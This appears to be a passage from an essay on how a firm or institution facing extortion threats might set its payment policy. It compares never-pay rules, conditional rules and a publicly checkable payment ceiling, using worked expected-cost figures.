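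Defenders of a conditional rule can answer that the never-pay rule is simple to state but often impossible to keep. Few people would believe that a hospital would let patients die to discourage future criminals, and threateners will attack if they don't believe it. The hospital would then either suffer the catastrophe or break its promise, as the American and Israeli governments did over hostages. A conditional rule already includes payment in the worst cases, so the target can keep it even when the threat is terrible. The rule can still deter threateners as long as they expect to gain less from an attack than it costs them.

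Rare disasters make this argument much stronger. Suppose one case in a hundred would cost the firm 500, and the costs of the others are spread evenly from 0 to 10 as before. Always refusing now costs an average of about 10 per threat, while the firm with a premium of 6 still loses about 3.6 when the demand is 2. The conditional rule would have to attract nearly 180% more threats before it cost more than always refusing.

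But the same disasters let a threatener ask for far more. A demand of 400 would succeed one time in a hundred and bring in 4 on average, well above the cost of an attack. To deter such demands, the firm needs a ceiling on what it will pay. If it refuses everything above 40, a threatener gains at most 0.4 on average from these disasters. But the firm must then accept a loss of 500 when someone demands 41.

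Like the never-pay rule, a ceiling can be checked by outsiders who don't know the firm's losses. One confirmed payment of more than 40 would prove that the firm had broken it. The firm could announce the ceiling, stake its credibility on it or ask an insurer to enforce it, and use the threshold rule for smaller demands. Threateners would still have to infer the premium from the firm's record, but they would know the most they could gain from a single attack.
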